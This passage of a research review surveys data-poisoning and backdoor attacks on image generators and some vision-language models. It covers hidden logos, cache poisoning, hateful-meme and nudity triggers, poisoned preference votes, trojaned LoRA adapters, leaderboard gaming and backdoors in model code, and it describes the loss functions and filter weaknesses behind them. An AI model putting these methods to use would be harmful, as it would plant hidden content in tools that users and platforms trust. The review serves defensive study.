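In the second version, the attacker publishes a poisoned generator that adds the faint logo itself. This is hard to train because a diffusion model tends either to leave out such a faint pattern or to turn it into an obvious logo. Sun and colleagues solved this with a special multi-stage training procedure. When they tried the Silent Branding method instead, the model rarely drew a logo, and every logo it drew was visible. So there is no evidence so far that an attacker could make a model add faint logos by planting data in someone else's training set.

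When the poisoned model had inserted the logo, Gemini made it visible in 44.2% of cases and GPT Image in 43.2%. The logo was invisible before the edit and visible after it in 31.2% of cases for Gemini and 33.2% for GPT Image. The paper describes these last two figures as shares of all cases, but they are derived from the first two, which exclude pictures where the model failed to insert a logo. The shares of all generated pictures must therefore be lower.

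A victim of either version would probably blame the editor, since the logo first becomes visible in its output. To prevent this, the researchers have a small model repaint plain backgrounds before the picture goes to the editor. They report success rates of 87.4% for the service and 92.3% for the poisoned model, but they appear to count every picture without a logo as a success, and about half of the pictures had no visible logo even without repainting. If so, repainting reduced the share of the service's pictures with a visible logo from about one in two to one in eight.

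### Logos through a shared cache

A logo can also reach users when nobody has tampered with the training data or the model and the operator is honest. Removing noise step by step takes a lot of computation, so some image services use approximate caching: they save half-finished pictures and reuse them when another user enters a similar prompt. The early steps largely settle the layout, and the later steps adapt the details to the new prompt.

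*Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Sun, Jie and Liu, 2025) describes how an ordinary customer of an image service can get a logo into other people's pictures. The attacker works out what kinds of prompt other people have entered, then enters similar ones that also describe a logo. The service saves the half-finished pictures and reuses them for similar prompts, so anyone who later enters a prompt close enough to one of the attacker's may get a picture with the logo.

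The researchers tested the attack on their own rebuild of a caching system that Adobe had published, not on a real service, and fed it real users' prompts from public collections. They planted 50 prompts for each of six logos. In the largest test, with a million user prompts, 3,646 prompts reused a poisoned entry when the system ran FLUX, and 2,104 of the resulting pictures showed the logo. With Stable Diffusion 3, 4,931 prompts reused a poisoned entry, but only 1,360 pictures showed the logo, because that model often failed to draw logos even when a prompt described them.

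In the FLUX run with a million prompts, the attack put a logo into about 0.2% of the pictures, far less than a poisoned dataset can achieve in a single model. But its victims are customers of a live service, who never downloaded anything from the attacker. Retraining or replacing the model wouldn't be enough to stop the attack, because the weakness is in the cache. The operator can check saved pictures for logos, choose at random among several suitable entries instead of always reusing the closest one, and slow down customers who send thousands of prompts to learn what the cache contains.

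## How can harmless prompts be made to yield hateful or explicit pictures?

An attacker can fine-tune a model to link a harmless prompt to a hateful picture, much as others link a backpack to a logo, and then publish the model. Wu and colleagues' model generated Pepe the Frog from the prompt "a photo of a cat". They ran the same experiment with three other memes, including the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature. In their scenario, the attacker picks a prompt that members of the targeted group are likely to type. In their experiments, the researchers mostly used prompts about cats and dogs and avoided prompts tied to the group that a meme attacks, so as not to publish a ready-made attack.

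The researchers collected variants of each meme from the message board 4chan, gave them all the same caption, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 5, 10, 20 or 50 of them. The attacker in this setup controls the whole training run, rather than only adding pictures to the training data.

### How many pictures does it take?

For each poisoned model, the researchers generated 100 pictures from the chosen prompt and compared them with the original meme. They used BLIP, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and averaged the results:

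S = (s(x₁, y) + … + s(x₁₀₀, y)) / 100

Here y is the meme, x₁ to x₁₀₀ are the generated pictures, and s applies the SSCD score's formula to BLIP's numbers.

With five training pictures, the average similarity was 77.31% for the Happy Merchant and 52.85% for Pepe. These percentages are not success rates. By the same measure, the unpoisoned model's pictures of cats were 60.49% similar to its pictures of trucks, so a score of 52.85% is weak evidence of any resemblance to Pepe. The pictures in the Pepe test were a mixture of realistic cats and cartoon-style cats.

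Twenty training pictures were enough for all four memes, and with 50, Pepe's red lips were prominent and the cat's ears and whiskers had almost disappeared. But adding more pictures had less effect each time. The Happy Merchant's score reached 81.34%, only four points more than with five pictures. The researchers suspect that Stable Diffusion learns some visual features more easily than others, but they didn't test this. They also didn't ask anyone, including members of the targeted groups, whether the pictures were recognizable or offensive.

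### The meme spreads to other prompts

The model trained to draw the Happy Merchant for "cat" also drew it for dogs, trucks and aeroplanes. To find out why, Wu and colleagues measured how alike these things are to the model, which may differ from how alike they seem to people. They had the original model draw 100 pictures of each and averaged the similarity over every possible pair:

S(a, b) = (1 / 100²) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(aᵢ, bⱼ)

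where the aᵢ might be pictures of cats and the bⱼ pictures of dogs. Dogs came out closest to cats, and trucks furthest away. The closer something was to cats, the more its pictures resembled the meme after the attack, and the same pattern appeared when "dog" was the poisoned word. Four concepts are too few to pin down the relationship, but it fits the interference between several attacks on one model, where training on one word also shifted related words.

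This spread is a problem for the attacker, because a company that tested a few ordinary prompts would see the meme and reject the model. The damage also appears in the FID, which rose from 40.4 for the original model to 91.9 after training on 20 pictures of the Happy Merchant. The researchers computed both scores from 2,000 captions in a standard photo collection.

Adding one clean picture of a dog to the training set repaired most of the damage. The FID fell to 49.4, and the model drew normal dogs again. It also drew normal trucks and aeroplanes, although the clean picture showed neither. For the other three memes, the FID returned to within 2.3 points of the original.

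The clean picture has to show something close to the poisoned concept. When the researchers added ten pictures of cartoon cars instead, prompts for dogs still produced the meme, with a similarity of 80.16%.

### Strength against stealth

The clean dog picture made the attack harder to notice but also slightly weaker. Similarity to the Happy Merchant fell by 10.92% for dog prompts, as intended, but also by 5.39% for cat prompts, because cats and dogs are closely related concepts in the model. Adding more poisoned pictures makes the attack stronger but easier to notice. In one series, the FID rose from 46.8 with five pictures to 160.3 with 50, a loss of quality that users would notice.

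An attacker can partly avoid this trade-off by choosing a prompt that already describes the meme. With only five pictures, the caption "a photo of a cartoon frog" gave a similarity to Pepe of 84.86%, compared with 49.32% for "a photo of a dog". The FID was 43.4, close to the original. Some of that similarity probably doesn't come from the poison, since any cartoon frog looks a little like Pepe. The attacker also can't freely choose the victims, because people who ask for cartoon frogs may not belong to the group the meme is meant to insult.

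### Backdoors also distort what they point to

The side effects above occur around the prompt that sets off the attack. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) found that a backdoor can also disrupt prompts for the content it was built to produce. They studied Rickrolling, an older attack that retrains the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that a hidden trigger adds a style, such as black and white. Without the trigger, the encoder is supposed to work as before, but the poisoned model produced a colour picture when given a prompt for a black-and-white photo of a cat.

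To measure the damage, they compared the encoder's output for the same prompt before and after the attack:

drift(x) = 1 − cos(f(x), f′(x))

where f is the original encoder, f′ the poisoned one, and cos the cosine similarity of their outputs. They wrote 120 prompts that asked for the style in ordinary words and 120 that used neutral words such as "photo". None contained the trigger. For the black-and-white backdoor, the average drift was 9.43 times as large for the related prompts as for the neutral ones. It was 3.17 times as large when the backdoor added blur, and 1.50 times when it added a dog. These ratios don't tell us how many pictures went wrong, but they do show where the damage is concentrated.

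Chen and Zhu trace this to two conflicting aims in the attacker's training, which pulls prompts with the trigger towards the target style while trying to keep all other prompts where they were. Let D(x) = f′(x) − f(x) be the shift for a prompt x. For a prompt that differs from the target x₀ by a small amount δ,

D(x₀ + δ) ≈ D(x₀) + Jδ

where the matrix J describes how quickly the shift changes near the target. The target itself hardly moves, so D(x₀) is small. But J is large, and a slight change of wording can therefore produce a large shift. Their measurements fit this account: near the target, the shift varied more from prompt to prompt than elsewhere, and mostly in a few directions.

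The usual general benchmarks miss this because they average over prompts on all subjects. Suppose one caption in 100 asks for a black-and-white picture, and the attack lowers the score for those captions by 30%. The overall average then falls by about 0.3%, which looks like noise.

Poisoned training pictures can also cause this pattern. The researchers saw it after using the method of Nightshade, a tool for artists, to train a model on 100 mislabelled pet photos. They didn't test hateful or explicit targets.

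### Explicit pictures

Wu and colleagues repeated their attack with nudity in place of a meme. The harmless cat prompt then produced nude figures, while prompts for dogs still produced dogs. They give examples but no success rate, so their results show only that the attack is possible.

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 used a detector to filter explicit pictures out of its training data. That may limit what the base model draws, but it can't stop someone from adding such pictures in later training and hiding the change in an adapter that appears to do something else.

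### Why filters miss hateful symbols more often than nudity

Many image services run a filter over finished pictures, and most such filters are better at finding nudity than hate. *UnsafeBench* (2024) compared eight of them on about 10,000 labelled pictures, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe, and R is the share of unsafe pictures that the filter flags. Seven of the eight filters covered sexual content, with scores between 0.62 and 0.85. Only five covered hate, and the best of them scored 0.533. The two filters that did best on hate both passed 58 of the hateful pictures, including some that showed the Happy Merchant.

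*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project that collects harmful output from image generators, supports the same conclusion. Its image filters caught 99.5% of the sexual pictures but only three of the ten hateful ones. Although the hateful sample is tiny, the gap is very wide.

Safety filters can miss hateful symbols partly because developers built many of them to catch sexual content. Stable Diffusion's safety checker focuses on sexual content and classifies Pepe the Frog as safe. Hateful symbols are also harder to define. Nudity is visible in the picture, but a cartoon frog is hateful only because of how people have used it, and a filter has to learn that separately for every symbol. New memes also appear constantly, so a filter's list of symbols soon goes out of date.

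More recent models are better at detecting such pictures. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) tested several systems on 39 pictures that plainly showed hate symbols. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 23.1% of them, a Microsoft moderation service 43.6%, and Q16, an openly available filter, 84.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged all 39 when asked whether the picture was hateful, offensive or inappropriate. The test included only hateful pictures, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o would reject harmless cartoons. Still, a company that can afford to check every picture with a good vision-language model would probably catch the best-known symbols.

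### Poisoned preferences

The attacks on memes and nudity required control of the training, but an attacker may also be able to plant harmful content through the votes that developers use to tune a generator. Duan and colleagues call their version BadReward. Some developers use the votes to train a second network, the reward model, which predicts the picture people would choose. Its training minimizes

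L = −E[log σ(r(p, x₊) − r(p, x₋))]

where r is the reward model's score for a picture made from prompt p, x₊ is the picture people chose, x₋ is the one they rejected, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen picture's score rises above the other's. The developer then trains the generator to earn high scores. Other developers leave out the reward model and train the generator on the votes directly.

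Suppose the attacker wants blood in pictures of traffic accidents. They take a good, bloodless picture of an accident and alter its pixels slightly, so that an image encoder gives it nearly the same numbers as a bloody one. The disguised pictures of Lu and colleagues use the same principle. The attacker submits the altered picture together with a visibly worse one, and honest voters choose the better picture. The training then treats the features of blood as something people like. The attacker doesn't tamper with the votes or the training, but must know which encoder the developer uses.

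The researchers added poisoned pairs to 44,900 real votes at a poisoning ratio of 2%. They trained two generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, in both ways. The table shows how often the planted feature appeared in pictures from prompts that didn't ask for it, according to a majority of three vision-language models.

| Subject and planted feature | SDXL: clean | SDXL: direct votes | SDXL: reward model | SD 3.5: clean | SD 3.5: direct votes | SD 3.5: reward model |
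|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident, blood | 3.13% | 51.56% | 60.94% | 4.69% | 40.63% | 92.58% |
| Attractive woman, black skin | 2.34% | 87.50% | 52.38% | 1.56% | 87.50% | 67.58% |
| Chief executive, baldness | 4.76% | 53.91% | 62.50% | 9.38% | 92.19% | 64.84% |
| Fruit, strawberry | 9.38% | 78.91% | 85.94% | 6.25% | 96.88% | 89.84% |
| Cat, anime style | 3.91% | 82.81% | 53.13% | 0.00% | 15.62% | 1.95% |
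| Old person, glasses | 26.56% | 96.88% | 84.38% | 7.81% | 92.19% | 87.50% |

Only the first row covers content that is unsafe in itself, and the attack worked in all four of its cases. The one clear failure was the anime cat in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The clean model had drawn no such cat in 256 pictures, and a reward can strengthen only what a model already draws now and then. Training directly on votes doesn't depend on this in the same way, but it did little better. The method may therefore work better for blood, which most models can draw, than for a hateful symbol that a model has never learned, though Duan and colleagues didn't test such a symbol.

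In a test of whether voters would behave as the attack requires, annotators who didn't know which pictures were poisoned preferred the altered picture in 91.67% of 120 pairs and flagged only one pair as suspicious. The best statistical check on the votes found only 6.4% of the poisoned pairs when set to flag 1% of the clean ones.

Filters that check finished pictures gave mixed results. Of 159 pictures with blood, Stable Diffusion's checker blocked 8 and Q16 blocked 149. But Q16 also blocked many accident scenes without blood, so only a quarter of all the accident pictures got through.

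### Losing safety without an attacker

A model can also start to produce unsafe pictures because someone fine-tuned it on harmless ones. Developers and researchers have several ways to retrain a generator not to draw nudity or violence. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) applied one of these methods to Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned the model on Pokémon pictures, and measured the share of unsafe pictures before and after.

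| How they added the safety training | How they fine-tuned | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | All weights | 9.20% | 13.60% |
| All weights | Adapter | 9.20% | 8.92% |
| Adapter | Adapter | 3.90% | 20.02% |

The effect is real but not universal, as one of the three combinations became very slightly safer. FLUX.1, a newer model, also produced more undressed figures after fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures, though the paper gives no rate. Before fine-tuning, FLUX.1 drew artists' signatures in only 3% of pictures, even when the prompts mentioned them. Afterwards it drew them in 25%, although the Pokémon pictures contained none.

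The model began producing more unsafe pictures early in fine-tuning, before it had picked up the Pokémon style. Kim and colleagues think that fine-tuning first undoes the safety training and only then teaches the model the new material. They tested this by subtracting the weight changes learned from Pokémon from the original model. The resulting model drew less nudity, which suggests that those changes contained something like the reverse of the safety training.

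Their remedy is to keep the safety training in a separate adapter, remove it during fine-tuning and put it back afterwards. The finished model then uses the weights

W + ΔW_safety + ΔW_style

where W is the original model. Because the safety adapter is absent while the model learns the style, ΔW_style can't learn to cancel it. The researchers report that this kept the model safe without making it worse at the new style.

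Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, tested 11 safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned the treated models on everyday photos, pictures with captions in four other languages, and artistic and medical pictures. Their robustness score is

R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the increase in harmful output, so 0.5 should mean no change. The published scores don't fit this formula. One method, SalUn, left the model with harmful output of only 0.2 on a scale of 100, yet its score of 1.000 after light fine-tuning would require a drop of more than seven points. The scores are therefore safer to read as a ranking, in which higher means that the safety training held up better.

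Scores varied widely between methods. After full fine-tuning on everyday photos, RECE scored 0.980 and UCE 0.942, while AdvUnlearn scored 0.159 and FMN 0.149. Nine of the 11 methods did worse when the captions were in other languages. Training only an adapter did less damage than full fine-tuning for six methods and more for four. Measured picture quality improved for all 11, so a developer who checked only quality would think the fine-tuning had gone well.

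Most of this evidence comes from old models. Alam and colleagues tried only two of the methods on Stable Diffusion 3, where UCE again held up better than ESD. The experiments also tested safety training alone. A commercial service may filter prompts and finished pictures too, and fine-tuning the generator does not remove those filters.

Fine-tuning a poisoned model on harmless images doesn't necessarily remove the poisoning. Wu and colleagues took a model that produced the Happy Merchant meme when prompted for a cat and fine-tuned it on ten pictures of a cartoon car. The model learned to draw the car, but the images it generated for "cat" were still more than 75% similar to the meme. The test was short, and longer training on varied photos that included cats might have removed more of the poisoning.

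## What changes when the poison travels in a shared adapter?

Wu and colleagues imagine an attacker who publishes a whole poisoned model and needs a company to adopt it. An adapter reaches people more easily because they can add it to a model they already use. According to a company case study cited in *Customization under Fire* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), Civitai alone trained about 868,000 adapters a month. Adapters matter less on Hugging Face, but they still made up about 900,000 (3.3%) of its 27.5 million image generator downloads in one month of 2025, according to *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025).

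Users choose an adapter by its preview pictures, description, ratings and number of downloads. They often combine several adapters and upload the mixture as a new one. People who download the mixture may never have heard of the adapters that went into it.

The publisher of an adapter controls its training, but users decide which base model to add it to, how strongly to apply it and what to mix it with. Any of these choices could break a backdoor.

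### From personalization to adapters

Backdoors of this kind began with personalization. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024) described how attackers can use DreamBooth or textual inversion to tie a phrase to a subject they choose. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated this attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *When LoRA Betrays* and measured a success rate of 82.5%. They object that its triggers are often conspicuous and that the victim has to download an altered base model.

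The attack is hard to move into an adapter. When Chen and colleagues modified Huang and colleagues' method to train only an adapter, it succeeded in at most 3.2% of cases. The obvious approach is to train an ordinary adapter on a mixture of clean and poisoned pictures. This worked about 5% of the time for Lyu and colleagues and hardly ever for Chen and colleagues.

One likely reason is that an adapter has few numbers to adjust, yet must learn both its advertised style or subject and a very different response to a similar prompt. The training data were also scarce, as Chen and colleagues gave each of the older methods only 50 pictures, ten of them poisoned. The low rates therefore don't show that adapters resist poisoning in general.

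### Tying a general idea to a brand

Chen and colleagues call their method PoisonLoRA. One of its two variants, "concept hijacking", is aimed at ordinary users. The attacker ties a common word to a message, so that pictures of sports, for example, contain a Nike logo. In another test, the researchers tied a common word to a made-up web address that appears in the picture, as a scammer might to lure people to a fake website.

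The attacker starts from a popular adapter, say one that makes pictures look like oil paintings, and uses it to generate a few clean pictures. Each clean picture gets a poisoned twin, with the logo or web address added to the picture and the common word added to the caption. The attacker then trains a new adapter to minimize

E‖ε̂_new − ε̂_old‖² + λ₁ E‖ε̂_new − ε‖² (poisoned pictures) + λ₂ E‖ε̂_new − ε‖² (clean pictures)

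where ε is again the added noise, and ε̂_new and ε̂_old are the noise predictions with the new and the popular adapter. The first term, computed on the clean pictures, makes the new adapter imitate the popular one. The second teaches it to draw the logo or address when the prompt contains the common word, and the third helps to keep the training stable. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

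Chen and colleagues report that fewer than 20 generated pictures are enough for the attack. In the web-address test, the success rate rose from under 30% with five training samples to nearly 100% with 15. But an appendix describes using 30 generated pictures per adapter, plus the example pictures from the adapter's public page, so the figure of fewer than 20 may not apply to every test.

### A secret key for prohibited pictures

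The other variant, "task injection", hides a function that only people with a secret key can use. The adapter works as advertised for everyone else, but a prompt with the key produces sexual or bloody pictures. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could sell the key or use it to embarrass a service that offers the adapter.

This variant needs no training pictures. A diffusion model processes the prompt through attention layers, which turn each word into numbers that determine where the word affects the picture and what it contributes. The attacker edits the adapter's weights in these layers until the key produces the same numbers as words for the prohibited content. A second loss term penalizes changes to the numbers for ordinary prompts. The edit took about 17 seconds, whereas training a normal adapter took almost five minutes.

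The edit redirects the key to something the model can already draw, so it doesn't teach the model any new content. Someone who runs the model at home could type the ordinary words for it instead. The hidden key matters mainly on services that block those words, though a service that also checks finished pictures might still stop the result.

### Training for the worst case

An attacker can't know which base model a user will choose. Let W be the weights of the attacker's base model, Δ the adapter's weight changes and α its intended strength. If the user's base model differs from the attacker's by e, and the user changes the strength by a, the resulting weights are

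W + e + (α + a)Δ = W + α(Δ + δ), where δ = (e + aΔ) / α

Changing the base model and the strength is equivalent to keeping both fixed and changing the adapter by δ. The same formula covers merging, because adding a second adapter also changes the weights, and that change can be included in e.

The attacker therefore looks for an adapter that still works under the most damaging disturbance up to a certain size ρ:

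min_Δ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} L(W + α(Δ + δ))

Here L combines the loss for the attack with the loss for the adapter's normal function. Because searching for the worst δ at every training step would take too long, Chen and colleagues take one step of length ρ in the direction that raises L fastest, then adjust the adapter to lower the loss at that point. This favours "flat" solutions, where moderate changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

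The reasoning covers only disturbances up to ρ, and a very different base model may lie outside that range. It's also unclear how much the worst-case training helps the attack survive a changed base model or a merge. Chen and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on poisoned pictures, but that failed even on the original base model with nothing merged, so the comparison can't answer the question.

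### How often it works, and how often by accident

The experiments used seven popular adapters, eight base models and more than 200,000 generated pictures. All seven adapters were made for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and an adapter fits only models with the same architecture. The eight base models are therefore closely related, and the results don't show whether the findings hold for newer generators such as FLUX.

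The main test covered four attacks, each on five adapters. Accidental activation means that the hidden content appeared when the prompt contained neither the hijacked word nor the key. The researchers subtracted the rate for the unpoisoned adapter.

| Hidden content | Success rate | Accidental activation, ordinary prompts | Accidental activation, prompts with the adapter's style word |
|---|---|---|---|
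| Web address | 86.4–97.8% | 0% | 2% |
| Nike logo | 91.2–96.4% | 0–4% | 0–6% |
| Sexual content | 84.8–99.2% | 0–4% | 0–6% |
| Blood | 90.0–100% | 0% | 0% |

The unpoisoned adapters also produced Nike logos in 4.4% to 11.0% of pictures when the prompt contained the hijacked word, so poisoning raised the rate by more than 80 percentage points.

The success rates may be slightly too high because people carefully reviewed the pictures rejected by automated checks but only skimmed the accepted ones. GPT-4o checked for the logo and the web address, and two other models checked for blood and sexual content. Their false alarm rate was still only 2% or less in a separate comparison with human labels.

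The zeros for accidental activation are weaker evidence. The accidental activation rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests they come from 50 pictures each rather than the 500 used for the success rates. Zero accidents in 50 pictures would be compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

The attack's success also depends heavily on how strongly the user applies the adapter. The next table shows results for the web-address attack on an adapter for black-and-white line drawings, again apparently with 50 pictures per setting.

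| Strength | Success rate | Accidental activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 66% |

With this adapter's strength turned down to 0.8, the address would almost never appear, but at 1.5 it would appear in most pictures. Strengths above 1 are unusual, so few users would notice the address by chance, but someone inspecting adapters could try higher strengths on purpose. The Nike attack was less sensitive to strength and succeeded in 32% to 54% of cases even at half strength, depending on the adapter.

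### Does the poison survive merging?

Chen and colleagues merged the poisoned oil-painting adapter with a clean one for anime characters. With equal weights, the web address appeared in 97.0% of pictures when the prompt contained the hijacked word and both adapters' style words. Giving the clean adapter 1.5 times the weight lowered the rate to 72.8%. The rate dropped to 21.8% when the prompt left out the poisoned adapter's style word, so the poison works best when people use the merged adapter as intended, with both style words.

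The researchers also simulated a chain of users, each of whom merged the previous user's result with another clean adapter. At the end of the chain, the Nike logo and the web address each still appeared in 100% of the test pictures. The Nike logo appeared by accident in 7% of pictures after the first reported step, 14% after the next, and none after that.

According to the abstract, the poison survives "more than 5" remixes, but the test stopped at five. It may have involved only four merges, since the list of five adapters seems to include the poisoned one.

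How people merge adapters matters more than how many times they merge them. If each user averaged two adapters, the poisoned one would fall to half strength after the first merge and a sixteenth after the fourth. At half strength, the oil-painting adapter no longer produced the web address. A success rate of 100% at the end of the chain therefore suggests that the researchers added the adapters together without reducing the poisoned one. Users who turn each adapter down to balance a mixture would weaken the poison, perhaps without knowing it was there.

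The paper's comparison with a virus goes too far. A virus copies itself at full strength, but a poisoned adapter spreads only through the mixtures people make with it, and some of those mixtures dilute it. The experiment also simulated the chain of users rather than observing how adapters spread among real ones.

### The trial on Civitai and Liblib

Chen and colleagues also uploaded poisoned adapters to Civitai and Liblib, a Chinese sharing platform, and generated pictures with the platforms' online services. The platforms' checks did not flag the test files. The researchers tested only the logo and web-address attacks, because producing sexual or bloody pictures would have broken the platforms' rules.

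The attacks also worked on base models that the attacker hadn't trained the adapter for. On Civitai, success rates were 94% to 99% for the logo and 94% to 100% for the web address. On Liblib, they were 83% to 100% for the logo and 87% to 93% for the address.

Accidental activation was more common than the "near-zero" rate in the paper's introduction suggests. The web address never appeared by accident, but the Nike logo did in up to 24% of pictures on Civitai and 27% on Liblib. The rate depended on the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise step by step. The extra logos might not bother an advertiser, since users could easily think they appeared by chance.

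The pictures' quality wouldn't reveal the attack either. In blind comparisons of pictures made from prompts without the hijacked word, people preferred the poisoned adapter's picture about half the time (40% to 60%, depending on the adapter).

The researchers kept all poisoned adapters in the trial private and deleted them afterwards. This protected other users, but it also meant nobody else could report the files. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether poisoned adapters would survive user complaints or later scans.

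To find out whether an unknown uploader could attract users, the researchers published harmless variants of popular adapters, which gained more than 100 downloads within a day. No outsider downloaded a poisoned file. This makes it plausible that a free, poisoned copy of a popular adapter would find its first victims, but not that it would spread widely.

An ethics board approved the research, which included a paid, anonymous survey about picture quality. The people who downloaded the harmless copies were also unknowingly part of an experiment. The researchers reported the attack to both platforms twice before publication. Both platforms acknowledged the report, but neither had described detailed plans for a fix by the time of the paper. The researchers share their code only with verified researchers and platform security teams.

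### An ordinary adjective as the trigger

MasqLoRA, an attack Lyu and colleagues published in February 2026, also hides in an adapter that otherwise works normally, but its trigger is a common adjective placed before the adapter's own subject. For instance, an adapter for drawing cars produces a cat when the user puts that adjective before "car". The phrases with and without the adjective are so similar that ordinary training does not reliably separate them.

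MasqLoRA solves this by changing what the adjective means to the text encoder. During training, it adds the loss

(1 − s₁)² + (1 + s₂)²

where s₁ is the similarity between the encoder's numbers for the adjective and for "cat", and s₂ the similarity between its numbers for the adjective and for "car". The loss falls as the adjective moves towards "cat" and away from "car". When the researchers gave this loss too much weight, ordinary prompts for cars produced cats as well.

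They tested three such swaps, with 5,000 triggered pictures for each. The attack succeeded in 99.8% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. The success rates were lower, from 75.1% to 88.1%, when they hid nudity, violence and four other kinds of unsafe content in adapters for artistic styles.

| | PoisonLoRA, common word | PoisonLoRA, secret key | MasqLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who activates it | Ordinary users | People who know the key | Ordinary users who add the adjective |
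| What the attacker needs | A popular adapter and a few generated pictures | A popular adapter, no pictures | A small dataset, 30% poisoned |
| Models tested | Variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | A variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL |
| Success rate | 86–98% | 85–100% | Over 99% for objects, 75–88% for unsafe content |
| Mixed with | Several clean adapters | One clean adapter | Up to three other poisoned adapters |
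| Trial on a platform | Yes | No | No |

MasqLoRA has the highest success rate, but swapping a car for a cat is a different task from adding a small logo to a picture. Neither group tested the other's method.

The merging tests aren't comparable either. Lyu and colleagues combined up to four poisoned adapters, which lowered the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 91.6% for objects and from 81.4% to 65.5% for styles. The pictures also matched ordinary prompts less well, so a user might discard the merged adapter for poor quality before noticing any poison. Only Chen and colleagues designed their attack to survive a change of base model, and only they tested this.

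Shared adapters can also carry attacks on language models. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (December 2025) describes one that uses adapters anyone can download. Lyu and colleagues cite it among several language-model attacks. Its success rates can't be compared with those of PoisonLoRA and MasqLoRA because it affects text rather than images.

### Climbing a leaderboard

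A poisoned file has an effect only if people use it, and a high leaderboard rank can attract users. Suri and colleagues studied this with whole models rather than adapters. They fine-tuned all of SDXL on 300 poisoned and 200 clean pictures, so that one common word in a prompt made a Nike logo appear on people's clothes. The logo appeared in 96.9% of pictures from prompts with that word, up from 0.9% before fine-tuning.

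No public leaderboard ranked image generators by automatic tests, so the researchers built one. The poisoned model rose from sixth to fourth place for how well its pictures matched their prompts, but dropped slightly in the FID ranking. The prompt-matching score measures whether a picture shows what the user asked for, so an extra logo may barely lower it. The improvement may have come from the training pictures, which the researchers made with a newer OpenAI generator.

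Other leaderboards rank models by votes. A visitor enters a prompt, sees two pictures from unnamed models and picks the better one. An attacker could enter prompts with the chosen word, recognize the poisoned model by the logo in its picture and vote for it. In a simulation, Suri and colleagues identified their model without error.

The study didn't include submitting the model to a real leaderboard or casting any votes, so it doesn't show how far such a campaign would get. Only one of the two voting leaderboards for image generators that it examined accepted outside submissions. For adapters, download counts and popularity lists on sharing sites play a role similar to that of leaderboards.

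### Backdoors in the model's code

An adapter contains only weight changes, but a downloaded model often comes with code for running it. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into that code. The attacker needs neither poisoned pictures nor retraining.

A model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, h. The altered code changes this list at one layer to

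h + s · T

where T is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Without the trigger, the model gives exactly the same results as before. With it, the code adds a fixed list of numbers, s, that pushes the model towards the attacker's goal.

To find s, the attacker runs two sets of prompts through the model. Prompts in one set mention the desired content, such as violence, and prompts in the other don't. The attacker averages h over each set and subtracts:

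s = λ(average with the content − average without it)

where λ sets the strength. Because this adds something to h without deleting what is already there, the rest of the scene can stay much as the user described it.

Briglia and colleagues put such code into the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, and show examples in which harmless prompts with the trigger produced nudity or violence. They also tested two models that answer questions about pictures. The trigger made these models refuse 98.7% to 100% of harmless questions, while their accuracy on questions without the trigger stayed the same.

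Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the code that checks for the trigger, because that code has no weights to train. Someone who examines only the model's trained weights could also miss the backdoor.

The attacker still has to get the code onto the victim's computer. Hugging Face's software runs code supplied with a model only if the user allows it. But models from Microsoft, Salesforce and other well-known companies require the same permission, so many developers are used to granting it. Most users of a finished adapter don't have to make this decision, because the adapter runs on code they already have.

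## Can poisoned data or a poisoned model be detected and repaired?

A developer who collects training pictures can check them for poison before training starts. Someone who downloads a finished model or adapter can check only its weights and the pictures it makes.

### Checking pictures one at a time

A common filter for web data compares each picture with its caption. A network called CLIP turns both into lists of numbers, and the developer discards pairs whose lists differ too much. This removes a picture of a statue captioned "cat", but attacks that hide a logo or a piece of a painting use captions that fit the picture. Jang and colleagues found that blending a logo into a Midjourney picture changed its score for similarity to the caption by only 0.008 on average, and pasting a logo on top changed it by 0.015.

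Duplicate removal and copy detection usually compare whole pictures. They would probably miss the pictures planted by SilentBadDiffusion, because each contains only one element of the copyrighted work.

### Looking at many pictures together

The repeated part shows up only when someone compares pictures. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o several pictures at once and asked about the set. Once GPT-4o had found the logo in one picture, it kept finding the logo in the pictures that followed. They support this with examples and leave an efficient version to future work, because processing so many pictures at once takes a lot of computation.

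The size of the problem depends on the poisoning ratio. If a share r of the dataset contains the logo, and a checker draws k pictures at random, the chance that at least two of them contain it is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ − kr(1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹

A random batch of 20 pictures has a 98% chance of containing at least two poisoned ones at a poisoning ratio of 25%, a 26% chance at 5%, and less than a 2% chance at 1%. Checking random batches should therefore work against the trigger-free logo attack, which needs to poison a large share of the dataset. A single batch would usually miss the version tied to backpacks, which put the logo into almost half of the backpack pictures at a ratio of 5%.

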